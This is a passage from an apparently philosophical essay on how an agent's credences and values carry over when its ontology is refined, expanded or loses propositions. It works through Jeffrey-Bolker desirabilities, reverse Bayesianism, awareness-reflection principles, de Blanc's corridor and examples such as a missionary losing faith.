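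A similar result holds for any algebra if the desirabilities are bounded. Suppose none is above K or below −K. The measure m(A) is P(A) × V(A), so its size is at most K × P(A). Stone's theorem turns propositions into sets of states, and standard results extend both P and m to more complicated sets of states, where the same limit applies. Any set with probability zero therefore also has an m of zero. This is the condition for the Radon-Nikodym theorem, a basic result about measures, which then guarantees that m has a density. A density is a function U on states such that

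m(A) = ∫ U dP,

where the integral is over the states in which A is true. Dividing by P(A) gives V(A) as the average of U over those states. So U is a utility function, and the agent's desirabilities are its conditional expected utilities.

The theorem determines U only up to sets of probability zero. Every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, so we could change the utility of the alternating sequence from 2/3 to a million without affecting the desirability of any proposition. Someone who believes that complete worlds have utilities may think there is a fact about which number is right, but that fact would make no difference to any of the agent's preferences.

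The same preferences can fit several pairs of P and V, as the football fan's do, so U also depends on which pair we start from. Even with U, we cannot recover preferences over all of Savage's acts.

Without the bound, U still exists if the agent meets all of Bolker's conditions, though it may take arbitrarily large values. But if the agent's preferences violate continuity, there may be no such function. Suppose the coin is fair and V(A) = 1/P(A) if A is compatible with endless heads, and 0 otherwise. Then "the first n tosses are heads" has a desirability of 2ⁿ, the tautology has a desirability of 1, and V obeys the averaging rule. On any sequence that includes a tail, the desirability drops to 0 at the first tail and stays there. Any U that fits these limits is therefore 0 everywhere except possibly on endless heads, which has probability zero, so its expected value is 0, not 1.

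We can describe the same preferences differently by applying Bolker's transformation with a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 0.5. The new desirabilities are V′ = 2V / (V + 1), which are never below 0 or above 2. The new probabilities are those of someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Endless heads now has a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 2, every other sequence has a utility of 0, and the expected utility is 1, as it should be. This does not work if "the first n tosses are tails" also has a desirability of −2ⁿ, because the desirabilities are then unlimited in both directions and c has to be 0.

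Even where U exists, the construction may not let us calculate it. A program can calculate the desirability of each more specific proposition without ever determining how close those values are to the limit. Demski's agent with the button has this problem.

### Learning within a fixed algebra

Since an algebra determines its states, an agent whose algebra never changes has a fixed set of states, whether or not anyone mentions them. The usual rule for learning keeps the algebra fixed. If the agent learns E, its new credence in A is

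P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

If A is not in the algebra, "A and E" has no probability, so the formula gives no credence in A either. Pérez Carballo concludes that an agent that learns only this way can never add a proposition to its algebra. The same holds for Jeffrey's more general rule, which covers evidence that makes E more likely without making it certain. It also holds for the rule for updating desirabilities.

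One of Pérez Carballo's examples involves unfamiliar organisms called reds. On Monday, you observe that some reds speed up in blue light and some in red light, and that these are mostly the same reds. On Tuesday, without any new evidence, it occurs to you that they may share an internal state, R, that causes both reactions. For a single red, Monday's algebra is built from two yes-or-no questions, which give four states and sixteen propositions. Adding the question of whether it is in state R gives eight states and 256 propositions. You could not have got from the smaller algebra to the larger one by conditioning on any of Monday's propositions.

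Pérez Carballo calls a change of credences an update if the algebra stays the same and an expansion if the algebra gains propositions. An expansion that leaves all the old credences unchanged is an extension. These terms describe credences, but values need the same distinctions. Jeffrey's theory uses a fixed algebra, so it shares the flaw in Savage's theory if that flaw is the fixed set of states. Replacing a utility function on states with desirabilities does not supply a rule for expansions.

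### Maps of propositions and maps of states

In another of Pérez Carballo's examples, you discover creatures shaped like cubes and spheres. Squeezing two of them together produces a new one, but the pattern of inheritance is confusing until you suppose there are two kinds of cube, pure and hybrid. Your old algebra has two states for each creature, and your new one has three.

Every old proposition has a counterpart in the new algebra. The map h takes each old proposition to its counterpart, so h("it is a cube") is "it is a pure cube or a hybrid cube", and h("it is a sphere") is "it is a sphere". This map preserves "and", "or" and "not", so it is a homomorphism. It also takes different propositions to different counterparts, so it is an embedding.

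Now take a new state, such as "hybrid cube". It settles every new proposition, including the counterparts of all the old ones. The old propositions whose counterparts are true in this state form a complete, consistent story in the old terms, so they are an old state, namely "cube". We can do this for any new state s:

φ(s) = the set of old propositions A such that h(A) is true in s.

Here φ maps "pure cube" and "hybrid cube" to "cube", and "sphere" to "sphere". Tressl proves that every homomorphism produces a map of states in this way, in the opposite direction. Conversely, if there are finitely many states, any map from new states to old ones produces a homomorphism from old propositions to new ones. If there are infinitely many, the map must also be continuous.

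So an embedding of the old algebra in the new one gives a map in the other direction, from new states to old ones. De Blanc had to construct this kind of map to translate a utility function. Someone who says that the agent can simply keep its old propositions is assuming that φ is already known.

Other changes of algebra also have counterparts among the states:

| Change in the algebra | Change in the states |
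|---|---|
| New propositions divide old ones | Several new states map to one old state |
| An old proposition becomes impossible | The states in which it was true disappear and the others remain |
| The agent stops drawing a distinction | Old states merge |

For example, if a woman becomes certain that God does not exist, her new states are the old ones in which there is no God. If an agent merely stops drawing a distinction, its new algebra is part of its old one. In that case, the map takes old states to new ones, so the agent cannot use it to look up an old utility for each new state.

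The two formalisms differ in what they carry over by default. When the chess program learns that tables have colours, φ does not depend on colour, so combining U with φ makes the program indifferent to it. If the program instead keeps the probabilities and desirabilities of its old propositions, that fixes only the average utility over the colours for each position, and leaves open whether checkmate is better on a green table. Colthurst placed this same constraint on new utility functions. To settle that question, the program needs a further rule for extending its values.

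### The corridor again

In de Blanc's corridor, the old algebra of propositions about the agent's position has 2⁴ = 16 members, and the new one has 2⁵ = 32. Each homomorphism from the old algebra to the new corresponds to a map from the five new cells to the four old ones, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 homomorphisms. Of these, 240 are embeddings, because their maps use all four old cells. Some of these embeddings swap the two ends of the corridor, so preserving "and", "or" and "not" does little to identify the right counterpart of each old proposition.

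Only six embeddings remain if φ preserves what the agent can see, mapping the left end to the left end, the right end to the right end, and cells that look like neither end to other cells that look like neither end. All six map "I am at the right end" to "I am in new cell 5". But each gives "I am in the third cell" a different counterpart, which can be new cell 2, 3 or 4 alone, or any two of them.

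The agent's moves cannot help us choose between the six, because no exact map respects the agent's observations and both of its moves. To respect a move, φ must map the cell the agent reaches in the new corridor to the cell the same move would have reached in the old one. Two moves right from the left end take the agent to new cell 3, so φ must map new cell 3 to old cell 3. But two moves left from the right end also take it to new cell 3, so φ would have to map that same cell to old cell 2 as well, which is impossible.

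The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* describes how to build an algebra by treating two sentences as the same proposition if a given theory implies that they are equivalent. The theory that the corridor has four cells implies that "I am two moves from the left end" and "I am one move from the right end" are equivalent, so both express the proposition "I am in cell 3". The theory that it has five cells implies that they cannot both be true, because the first puts the agent in cell 3 and the second in cell 4. Under the four-cell theory, the agent valued a single proposition and had no reason to ask which of the two sentences it cared about.

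"I am at the right end" could have had the same problem. In the old corridor it was equivalent to "I am three moves from the left end", which now describes cell 4. An agent that cared about the distance would stop there, one step short of the end. The proposition has a clear counterpart only if we give what the agent sees priority over its distance from the left end.

De Blanc's own map avoids the conflict by splitting new cell 3 between old cells 2 and 3. No proposition in the new algebra corresponds to this split, because a proposition about the agent's position is either true in new cell 3 or false there. To get such a proposition, we would have to divide new cell 3 in two with an imaginary coin toss and say that the agent is in old cell 3 if the coin lands one way, but the agent has no reason to believe in such a coin.

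But an agent does not have to carry over its whole algebra. "I am at the left end" and "I am at the right end" generate an algebra of just eight propositions, which embeds in both the old algebra and the new one. The goal of standing at the right end can be stated using only these eight, so it survives without any counterpart for the third cell. A preference for being further right does not survive, because it distinguishes between the two inner cells. The same holds for utility functions. The function (0, 0, 0, 1) assigns the same value to both inner cells, so we can redefine it on the three things the agent can see. We cannot do this with (0, 1, 2, 3), because it assigns the inner cells different values.

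## What happens to values when old propositions are divided

Refinement is the change of ontology most favourable to the artifact claim. The agent keeps all its old propositions and divides some of them into finer ones, so nothing it valued disappears. If the middle version of the claim is right, the agent's desirabilities should carry over without trouble.

### What coherence leaves open

Suppose the hiker gives "I walk to the coast" a desirability of 10. She then sees on a map that there are two routes, one over the cliffs and one through the woods. She thinks that if she walks to the coast, she will take the cliffs with probability 0.7 and the woods with probability 0.3. If walking to the coast is still worth 10, the averaging rule requires

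0.7 × V(cliffs) + 0.3 × V(woods) = 10.

Infinitely many pairs of desirabilities satisfy this equation, including these three:

| | V(cliffs) | V(woods) |
|---|---|---|
| She does not mind which route she takes | 10 | 10 |
| She prefers the cliffs | 16 | −4 |
| She prefers the woods | 4 | 24 |

All three pairs are coherent and agree with all her preferences from before she saw the map. As with the chess program and the colour of the table, translating a utility function from her old states would automatically give the first row, while Jeffrey and Bolker's theory allows any of the three.

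The equation also requires more than coherence, because Bolker's conditions do not connect preferences on two different algebras. If the hiker now gave the cliffs 16 and the woods 6, walking to the coast would be worth 13, and her preferences would be coherent both before and after the change. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 are also new, and her old algebra did not determine them. She needs a further rule to connect her new credences and desirabilities with her old ones.

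### Keeping credences in proportion

Most of the work on such rules is about credences, which matter here because they are the weights in every desirability. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule that requires agents to keep the ratios between their old credences when they become aware of new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state the rule for basic propositions, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". If A and B are incompatible basic propositions with credences above zero, then

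P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P gives the agent's credences before its awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards.

In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you expect tonight's film at the cinema to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy. You think German is twice as likely as French. If you then realise that the language could be easy or difficult to follow, that is a refinement. If you instead realise that the film could be a drama, they call this an expansion (in a narrower sense than Pérez Carballo's), because the new possibility seems to lie outside all the old ones. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep thinking German twice as likely as French in both cases. In the refinement, your credences stay at 2/3 for German and 1/3 for French. In the expansion, your credences in a thriller and a comedy can fall to make room for a drama, but the ratio between them must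 stay the same.

Bradley endorses a similar rule for theories like Jeffrey's, on which the agent's new credences, conditional on its old set of possibilities, should equal its old credences. Karni and Vierø apply the same idea to preferences, which they hold fixed conditional on the old possibilities. In a refinement the old possibilities still cover everything, so the hiker would keep all her old credences and preferences. This would justify keeping the value of 10 for walking to the coast, but it would not determine whether she prefers the cliffs.

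Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, you realise that films differ in how difficult their language is. It then occurs to you that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will probably choose an easy film. You associate easy language with thrillers, so your credence that the film is a thriller rises, say from 0.5 to 0.66. If a thriller is worth 6 to you and a comedy 10, the desirability of going to the cinema falls from 8 to 7.36, although you like thrillers and comedies as much as before.

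A defender of the rule could object that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you could not have concluded this before thinking of language as one way a film can be difficult. Other defences divide the change into two steps, or deny that "the film is a thriller" remains the same proposition, so they depend on what makes an old and a new proposition the same.

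The middle version of the artifact claim is compatible with this counterexample, because it allows desirabilities to change for reasons the agent recognises as its own. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives an example that is harder to reconcile with it. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give a credence of 1/3 to each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still don't know how common any of these views are, so you give each of the four a credence of 1/4, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

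Suppose the three original possibilities are worth 6, 3 and 0 to you. "Jan is a liberal or a centrist" was worth 4.5, and it is now worth (0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 3) / 0.75 = 5, even though your tastes are the same and you have no new information about Jan. Pettigrew considers the new credences reasonable because you would have chosen them if you had known about all four views from the start. But they make your values depend on how finely you have divided each possibility. If you then divided centrists in two and gave each of the five views a credence of 1/5, the value would return to 4.5.

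Pettigrew also takes six arguments for the usual rule of learning from evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they support three different rules. One rule places no constraint on the new credences, one places a modest constraint, and one is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

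A main assumption behind reverse Bayesianism is that becoming aware of new outcomes does not change people's risk preferences. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) reports that Ma and Schipper could not reject this assumption in a 2017 experiment. However, the participants only became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, not of anything that might change how they saw the world.

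Schipper's own argument is that even a slight doubt about one's credences can lead to an apparent violation of the rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the right credence in p is 1/2 and 10% confident that it is 2/3. It adopts the credence that it considers most likely to be right, which is 1/2. It then becomes aware of another proposition, q. There are many ways to extend a credence function from p to both p and q without changing the credence in p. If the agent divides its 90% equally among ten extensions of the first function, each gets 9%. If it gives the whole 10% to one extension of the second, that extension is now the most likely, and the agent's credence in p jumps to 2/3. (The extension that Schipper prints at this point gives p a credence of 3/4, but one printed earlier in the paper gives 2/3, as the argument requires.)

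The jump happens because the agent adopts the single most likely function. If it averaged all the functions, its credence in p would be about 0.52 both before and after the refinement. An agent that was unsure of its values and always acted on the most likely candidate would have the same problem. Refinement could split the support for one set of values among many detailed versions of it, and the agent would then act on a set that was less likely overall.

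### Whether every new proposition divides an old one

Expansion seems to threaten an agent's values more than refinement does, because the new possibilities appear to come from outside the agent's algebra. De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is really refinement.

De Canson gives the example of a wrapped book. The recipient thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Realising that the book may be a hardback or a paperback divides every possibility the recipient has considered, while realising that poems may be in prose or in verse divides just one. On the standard interpretation of Bayesian theory, learning about short stories also divides an existing possibility, though it seems to add a new one. This is because the tautology covers everything that is possible, whether or not the agent has thought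 of it. An algebra that contains "it is a novel" and "it is a collection of poems" must therefore also contain "it is neither", which philosophers call a catch-all proposition. Learning about short stories divides the catch-all into "it is a collection of short stories" and "it is something else again", and all the old propositions remain. In de Canson's view, growing awareness always makes the agent better able to tell possibilities apart.

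Many philosophers distrust catch-all propositions because, they argue, an agent that does not know what a proposition covers has no principled way to choose a credence for it. De Canson replies that we can know a lot about a catch-all without being able to list its contents. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither a novel nor poems. Physicists who know how many past theories scientists have abandoned can reasonably be confident that the right theory is one nobody has formulated yet. Ordinary propositions can be just as obscure. If an expert tells someone with no training in physics that the two leading theories are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, that person understands them no better than "some other theory".

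Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can have credences in catch-alls, but deny that rationality requires them. They doubt that "everything else" is well defined for an agent that can't grasp the full set of possibilities. In their model, an agent whose awareness grows replaces its whole set of possibilities with a new one. The dispute is largely about whether the tautology covers everything possible or only everything the agent has considered.

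De Canson's view seems to help the artifact claim. If every new proposition divides an old one, an agent that gives its catch-alls a credence above zero always has a desirability to start from. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, show that we can infer the desirability of a catch-all from an agent's preferences. In their example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home. You have a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud, and 0.2 in some kind of weather you have not thought of. Suppose the beach is worth 10 in sun and 4 in cloud, and staying at home is worth 3 in any weather. If you still prefer to stay at home, then

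0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × V(beach in other weather) < 3,

so the beach in other weather must be worth less than −13 to you. There can be good reasons for such a judgement. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker who is considering solar radiation management, a technique for limiting climate change, might expect its unforeseen effects to be bad because those of earlier major technologies were.

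A single desirability for a catch-all is not much help, though, once the agent has to divide the catch-all. Before the temperature agent learned quantum physics, it could have given some credence to "the world is not made of classical atoms". The quantum states would then all divide this proposition, so the change of physics would count as a refinement and involve no formal error, although the agent would also have to give up its old possibilities. But the agent would have had only one desirability for the whole catch-all, and it would now have to decide which quantum states were better than others, as the hiker had to do with her two routes.

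### Deferring to a more aware self

The hiker can't tell in advance which route she will prefer, but she can have expectations about it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection for agents that expect their awareness to grow. If you expect nothing else about you to change, your present credence in a proposition should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each is.

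Suppose you expect to think of the missing kind of weather before you leave for the beach. You believe your credences in sun and cloud will then be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Your present credence in each is 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because you now consider sun and cloud equally likely and will soon think one of them three times as likely as the other.

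Steele and Stefánsson defend the principle with a Dutch book. Suppose you think there is a probability of 0.5 that your later credence in sun will be 0.4. On the assumption that it will be, your present credence in sun should also be 0.4, but it is 0.6. You would then consider each of these bets fair:

| You win if | Price | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| It is sunny and your later credence is 0.4 | 0.30 | 1 |
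| Your later credence is not 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Your later credence is 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

You pay 0.70 for all three bets. If your later credence is not 0.4, they pay you 0.60, so you lose 0.10. If it is 0.4, the third bet pays you 0.20. The bookmaker then offers you 0.40 for a bet that pays the bookmaker 1 if it is sunny, and you accept because you now consider that price fair. This bet cancels your first one, so you again lose 0.10, whatever the weather.

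A second principle, Preference Awareness Reflection, says that if you expect only your awareness to grow, you should not expect your ranking of two actions to change. Someone who now prefers the beach but expects to prefer staying at home after thinking of the weather they had overlooked should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson consider this irrational because it means paying to act on less information. They contrast it with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy so that he can't have another child if he later wants one. This can be rational, because he remembers the sleepless nights better now than he will then.

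Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, extend these ideas to the values of outcomes. They are replying to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that we cannot rationally choose whether to have a child because we cannot know what it will be like. They suggest asking how you would judge the outcome if you were more aware but otherwise the same. If the possible later values of an outcome are v₁, v₂ and so on, its present value is

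v = P(v₁) × v₁ + P(v₂) × v₂ + …

For example, if you think being a parent is equally likely to turn out to be worth 30 or −10 to you, it is worth 10 to you now. The formula requires you to be sure that only your awareness will grow, to expect your credences in the relevant events to stay the same, and not to mind which values you end up with.

These principles constrain what agents expect now, not what they may come to value later. The value the hiker assigns to walking to the coast can rise to 13 when she sees the map, provided she also thought it might fall. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may predict even radical changes, as long as its present attitudes are the average of its possible later ones. This condition rules out changes in value that the agent expects on average, but it does not help the hiker choose a row of the table.

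### Dividing an option in order to choose better

London and Mohseni use a similar principle to argue that agents should welcome refinement. In their model, an agent considers dividing one of its options, A, into two more specific options. It does not know in advance what desirabilities, u₁ and u₂, or what credences, p₁ and p₂, it will give them, but it has a probability distribution over these four numbers. Their Refinement Reflection Principle requires

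V(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂)],

where E stands for the expected value. In other words, the present desirability of A is the one the agent expects it to have after refinement.

London and Mohseni prove that if A is one of the agent's best options, and the agent is uncertain about how A will divide, then the agent expects its best option after refinement to be better than its best option now. The larger of u₁ and u₂ is at least as high as a weighted average of the two, and higher whenever they differ. They assume a continuous distribution, so u₁ and u₂ differ with probability 1. The expected value of the larger number is therefore higher than the expected average, which is V(A).

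Suppose that, before looking at the map, the hiker thinks she is equally likely to end up valuing the two routes at 16 and −4 or at 4 and 24. These values average 10, which is what walking to the coast is worth to her, so she satisfies the principle. But after looking, she can take the better route, which is worth either 16 or 24. She therefore expects a walk worth 20, which is 10 more than if she set off without looking. (Her distribution is not continuous, but the argument only requires some chance that the routes will differ in value.) If each refinement loses her some utility and the expected gains get smaller, she should continue as long as the expected gain is greater than the loss.

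The gain comes from being able to choose between the parts. A bus passenger who learns that heavy traffic may be due to roadworks or to an accident may care which it is, but can't choose the cause. London and Mohseni's theorem does not apply to such refinements.

Their main example is an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first each sees only two options, which are to divide the orange or for both to try to get all of it. Each expects the same from either option, and the situation appears zero-sum. They then realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so "We divide the orange" splits into two options. If the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, both do better than they expected. If they divide it the other way, both do worse.

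Suppose a whole orange is worth 10 to each of them, and half the fruit with half the rind is worth 5. If nine tenths of the orange's value to the arborist is in the fruit, and nine tenths of its value to the baker is in the rind, then giving the arborist all the fruit and the baker all the rind is worth 9 to each. London and Mohseni prove that bargainers who don't yet know how they will value the parts can generally expect to gain in this way, and that they gain more when their priorities differ more. They prove a related result for zero-sum games, assuming that refinement changes the two players' payoffs independently. They note that this result does not hold for games like chess and poker, where the rules keep any new option zero-sum.

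London and Mohseni compare their reflection principle to the usual one for credences, but the comparison is not exact. The hiker gives "it stays dry" a desirability of 6.25. Suppose she is about to learn whether it will be sunny. If it will, that desirability will become 10, and if not, it will become 0, the value of a cloudy but dry day. Her credence in sun is 0.5, so she expects a desirability of 5, not 6.25. The numbers differ because a sunny day is certain to be dry, so the 10 should count for more than half. Steele and Stefánsson's formula excludes such cases by requiring the agent to expect its credences to stay the same. London and Mohseni allow the credence in the divided proposition A to change, so their principle must also assume that how A divides is not evidence about whether A is true. This assumption may be reasonable for options the agent freely chooses, but not for propositions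 in general.

### Whether the finer propositions were there all along

London and Mohseni assume that every finer proposition already belongs to the larger, fixed algebra of their ideal agent. These propositions include options the real agent has never thought of, because the real agent has a catch-all option that it can divide.

Their theorem does not depend on this assumption. The proof uses only the reflection principle and the distribution over four numbers, so it would work even if the new propositions did not come from a larger algebra. But the larger algebra has other uses in the model. It is atomless, as Bolker's theorem requires, and it guarantees that A is the same proposition before and after refinement, because both of the agent's algebras are parts of it.

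This guarantee is harmless for the orange, since "we divide the orange" clearly means the same thing to the arborist before and after. It is less useful in de Blanc's corridor. A single algebra can cover both corridors if it treats "there are four cells" and "there are five cells" as separate possibilities. But then the old cell 3 is a position in a four-cell corridor, and no position in the five-cell corridor is part of it, so the larger algebra contains the old and new propositions but does not match them to each other.

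The assumption also affects where the finer desirabilities come from. If an ideal version of the hiker already has a settled preference between the cliffs and the woods, looking at the map helps her discover it. The orange example fits this, because the arborist wanted seeds all along. London and Mohseni say that their results concern commitments the agent already endorses but can specify more precisely. But Colthurst's agent on the line has no preference between positions 40 and 49 to discover.

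*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) uses decision trees, which are diagrams in which each choice or chance event leads to several branches. Hammond's trees can gain branches that nobody could have described in advance, and they do not rely on a larger space of possibilities.

The main example is Odysseus, who must sail past the island of the Sirens. In the simplest tree, he can sail near the island and get home early, or avoid it and get home late. Then the sorceress Kirke tells him that sailors who come near hear the Sirens singing, stay to listen and die there. She adds the option of blocking everyone's ears with wax, and then the option of blocking only the crew's ears and having them tie Odysseus to the mast. Suppose getting home early is worth 10, getting home late 6, dying −100, and getting home early after hearing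 the Sirens 15. As the tree grows, the value of sailing near the island changes from 10 to −100, back to 10 and then to 15.

The tree as it stands before Kirke mentions the wax also shows why London and Mohseni's theorem needs options that the agent can actually choose. "Sail near the island" divides into "go on home" and "stay and die". The better part, "go on home", is worth 10, but no sailor who has heard the singing has ever had the willpower to choose it.

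Hammond's agent analyses as much of the tree as it can. Where it has to stop, it estimates how much the rest is worth, as chess programs do for positions they can't analyse to the end. It makes the best decision it can with these estimates, then adds detail to the part of the tree that is still relevant and decides again. The estimate for an unexplored branch plays the same role as the desirability of an undivided proposition. In chess, such an estimate can be right or wrong, because the rules determine how the game can continue and who has won. Before Kirke spoke, Odysseus had no comparable rules to determine how much hearing the Sirens and surviving would be worth.

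## What happens to values when old propositions are lost

An agent keeps everything it valued when it refines its ontology, but it loses something in an elimination. A valued proposition may turn out to be false, impossible or meaningless, or it may split so that no single new proposition corresponds to it. The strong version of the artifact claim has to cover all these cases.

### A valued proposition turns out to be false

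Suppose a missionary gives "souls are saved" a credence of 0.4 and a desirability of 10, and "no souls are saved" a desirability of 0. The desirability of the tautology is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. She thinks she is equally likely to spend the year preaching or stay at home. She thinks the probability that souls are saved is 0.6 if she preaches and 0.2 if she stays at home, so preaching has a desirability of 6 and staying at home has a desirability of 2.

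She then becomes certain that no souls are saved, because there are none. This is ordinary learning, so the new desirability of any proposition A is the old desirability of "A, and no souls are saved", and the desirability of the tautology drops from 4 to 0. The news is terrible, but it causes no formal error. She is now guided by the ranking she already had among propositions compatible with the news.

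The 0 does not reveal this ranking, because it is an average. Suppose she thinks that, if no souls are saved, the hungry are as likely to be fed as not:

| If no souls are saved | She cares only about souls | She also cares about the hungry |
|---|---|---|
| The hungry are fed | 0 | 3 |
| The hungry are not fed | 0 | −3 |

Both columns average 0. If she also cares about the hungry, she can turn the mission into a soup kitchen. If she cares only about souls, she is now indifferent to everything. Ranking everything equally meets all of Bolker's conditions, so her preferences are still coherent. They are also compatible with any credences, so nobody could work out her beliefs from them.

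Pärnpuu calls goals like hers warrantless, and gives the example of a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. People usually fare better because they have several reasons for what they do. Someone who disapproves of stealing because it is dishonest, because it is illegal and because a thief once robbed them will probably still disapprove if one of these reasons disappears.

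Becoming almost certain has a very different effect from becoming certain. Suppose the missionary still thinks souls are saved with probability 0.0015 if she preaches and 0.0005 if she does not. Preaching is then worth 0.015 and staying at home 0.005, so she will still preach if she cares only about souls. If she also cares about the hungry, she will have switched to the soup kitchen long before her credence gets this low.

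LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example of an ontological crisis in humans. Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), doubts that it is a severe one, if it is one at all, because an ontology of gods, people and matter differs from one of people and matter only in the number of gods. This is a fair point about how much the ontology changes, but how much the agent loses depends on how much of its value was in the part that disappeared. One commenter on the essay considers a believer who always put avoiding God's displeasure before everything else. This believer could ignore all other differences between outcomes, and after losing faith would suddenly have to deal with them.

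### Discoveries that also add new possibilities

The missionary's discovery only removed possibilities, but many discoveries also add new ones. The original version of reverse Bayesianism, the rule that growing awareness should preserve the ratios between old credences, assumed that every state the agent considered possible before a discovery was still possible afterwards. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops this assumption. It cites the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for differences in the speed of light that would reveal motion through the aether, a substance physicists thought filled empty space. The experiment found none, so physicists had to give up states they had considered possible, and the search for an explanation eventually led to special relativity.

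Their simpler example is an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. In their model, a state specifies what each available action would lead to:

| If he takes the drug | If he does not | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| He competes next month | He competes next year | 0.5 | 0 |
| He competes next year | He competes next year | 0.5 | Above 0 |
| He never competes again | He competes next year | Not yet considered | Above 0 |

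This changes when he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. He would need rehabilitation, so he could not compete next month, and he might never compete again.

Karni and his co-authors assume that a discovery does not change how an agent ranks two options if they differ only in old states that survive it. The ranking of options that differ in other states can reverse. The athlete at first had a reason to take the drug, because it might let him compete next month. After the discovery, taking it can only lead to the same result as not taking it, or a worse one.

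Karni and colleagues prove from this assumption and some standard axioms that an agent's credences in the surviving old states keep the same ratios to each other. If an agent has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in three states and a discovery rules out the first, the credences in the other two must stay in the ratio 3 to 5, however much credence goes to new states. The theorem doesn't determine how the athlete should divide his credence between the two states he has left, because only one of them is old.

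They also consider an agent that adds the new states first and rules out the old ones later, by ordinary learning. This agent can end up with the same credences, but the order matters if it has to act between the two steps. An athlete who had realised that he might never compete again, but not yet that he couldn't compete next month, might still take the drug.

A discovery can rule out different states for different agents, depending on how each agent explains it, and the model does not include these explanations. For example, many people think genetics refutes Lamarck's hypothesis that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, but Trofim Lysenko revived that hypothesis in the Soviet Union long after the discovery of genetics.

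The theorem has limited bearing on values because, in this model, the set of consequences can only grow, and the utilities of the old consequences, measured on a suitable scale, do not change. The athlete who can no longer compete next month still values doing so as much as before. The model therefore covers valued propositions that turn out to be false, but not the case where the athlete discovers that there is no such thing as competing.

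### A valued proposition turns out to be impossible or meaningless

Suppose the missionary instead adopts an ontology in which souls are impossible, and we map her old propositions to new ones in a way that preserves "and", "or" and "not". Then "souls are saved" becomes F, the impossible proposition, which has no desirability.

We cannot solve this by giving F the old value of 10. If "souls are damned" was worth −10 to her, it has also become F, and F can't be worth both 10 and −10. Everything she hoped and feared about souls is now the same proposition as "two and two make five", and the theory does not provide a replacement for any of it.

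The theory can still rank what remains if the old algebra included it, but sometimes it didn't. A physicist in 1880 might want her laboratory to be at rest in the aether, and recognise only two possibilities, that it is at rest and that it is moving through the aether. If there is no aether, neither is true, so both should become F. But "at rest or moving" was her old tautology, which has to become the new tautology, and "F or F" is F. No map that preserves "or" can therefore meet both requirements. If she had also recognised the possibility that there is no aether, she could have learned in the usual way that it was true, but she would have been left with whatever preferences she had about a world she had hardly thought about.

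It may be irrational for her to simply delete all her propositions about the aether. Carr argues in *Epistemic Expansions* (2015) that losing the ability to entertain a proposition is sometimes irrational. It is irrational to change your credence in a proposition without new evidence, and you change it if you stop having any credence in it. Carr also defends the stronger view that losing this ability is always irrational because no evidence could justify it, but the main argument does not depend on this.

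Some concepts have false presuppositions. Carr considers a misogynist insult and argues that it is wrong to apply the concept but not to possess it. If you gave it up, you would no longer know exactly what someone who used it believed, so it would be harder to talk them out of it. To stop applying a concept, you might give a credence of 0 to every proposition that applies it. Carr notes that this could include both a proposition and its negation, and ordinary probability theory does not allow both to have a credence of 0. The physicist has the same problem with "at rest" and "moving".

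Carr discusses only agents that either gain propositions or lose them, because intuitions about agents that do both are less clear. An agent that changes its theory of physics usually does both. But an agent's values provide another reason to keep the old propositions. If the missionary could no longer entertain "souls are saved", she could not state what she used to want or compare a possible substitute with it.

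### A valued proposition splits

In Newtonian physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and it is also the object's momentum divided by its velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass is momentum divided by velocity. For an object with speed v, where c is the speed of light,

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²).

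Relativistic mass equals rest mass for an object at rest and is nearly equal to it at everyday speeds. At 60% of the speed of light, it is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 times rest mass.

The philosopher Hartry Field used this example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued that the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity, and that we should think of it as partially referring to both.

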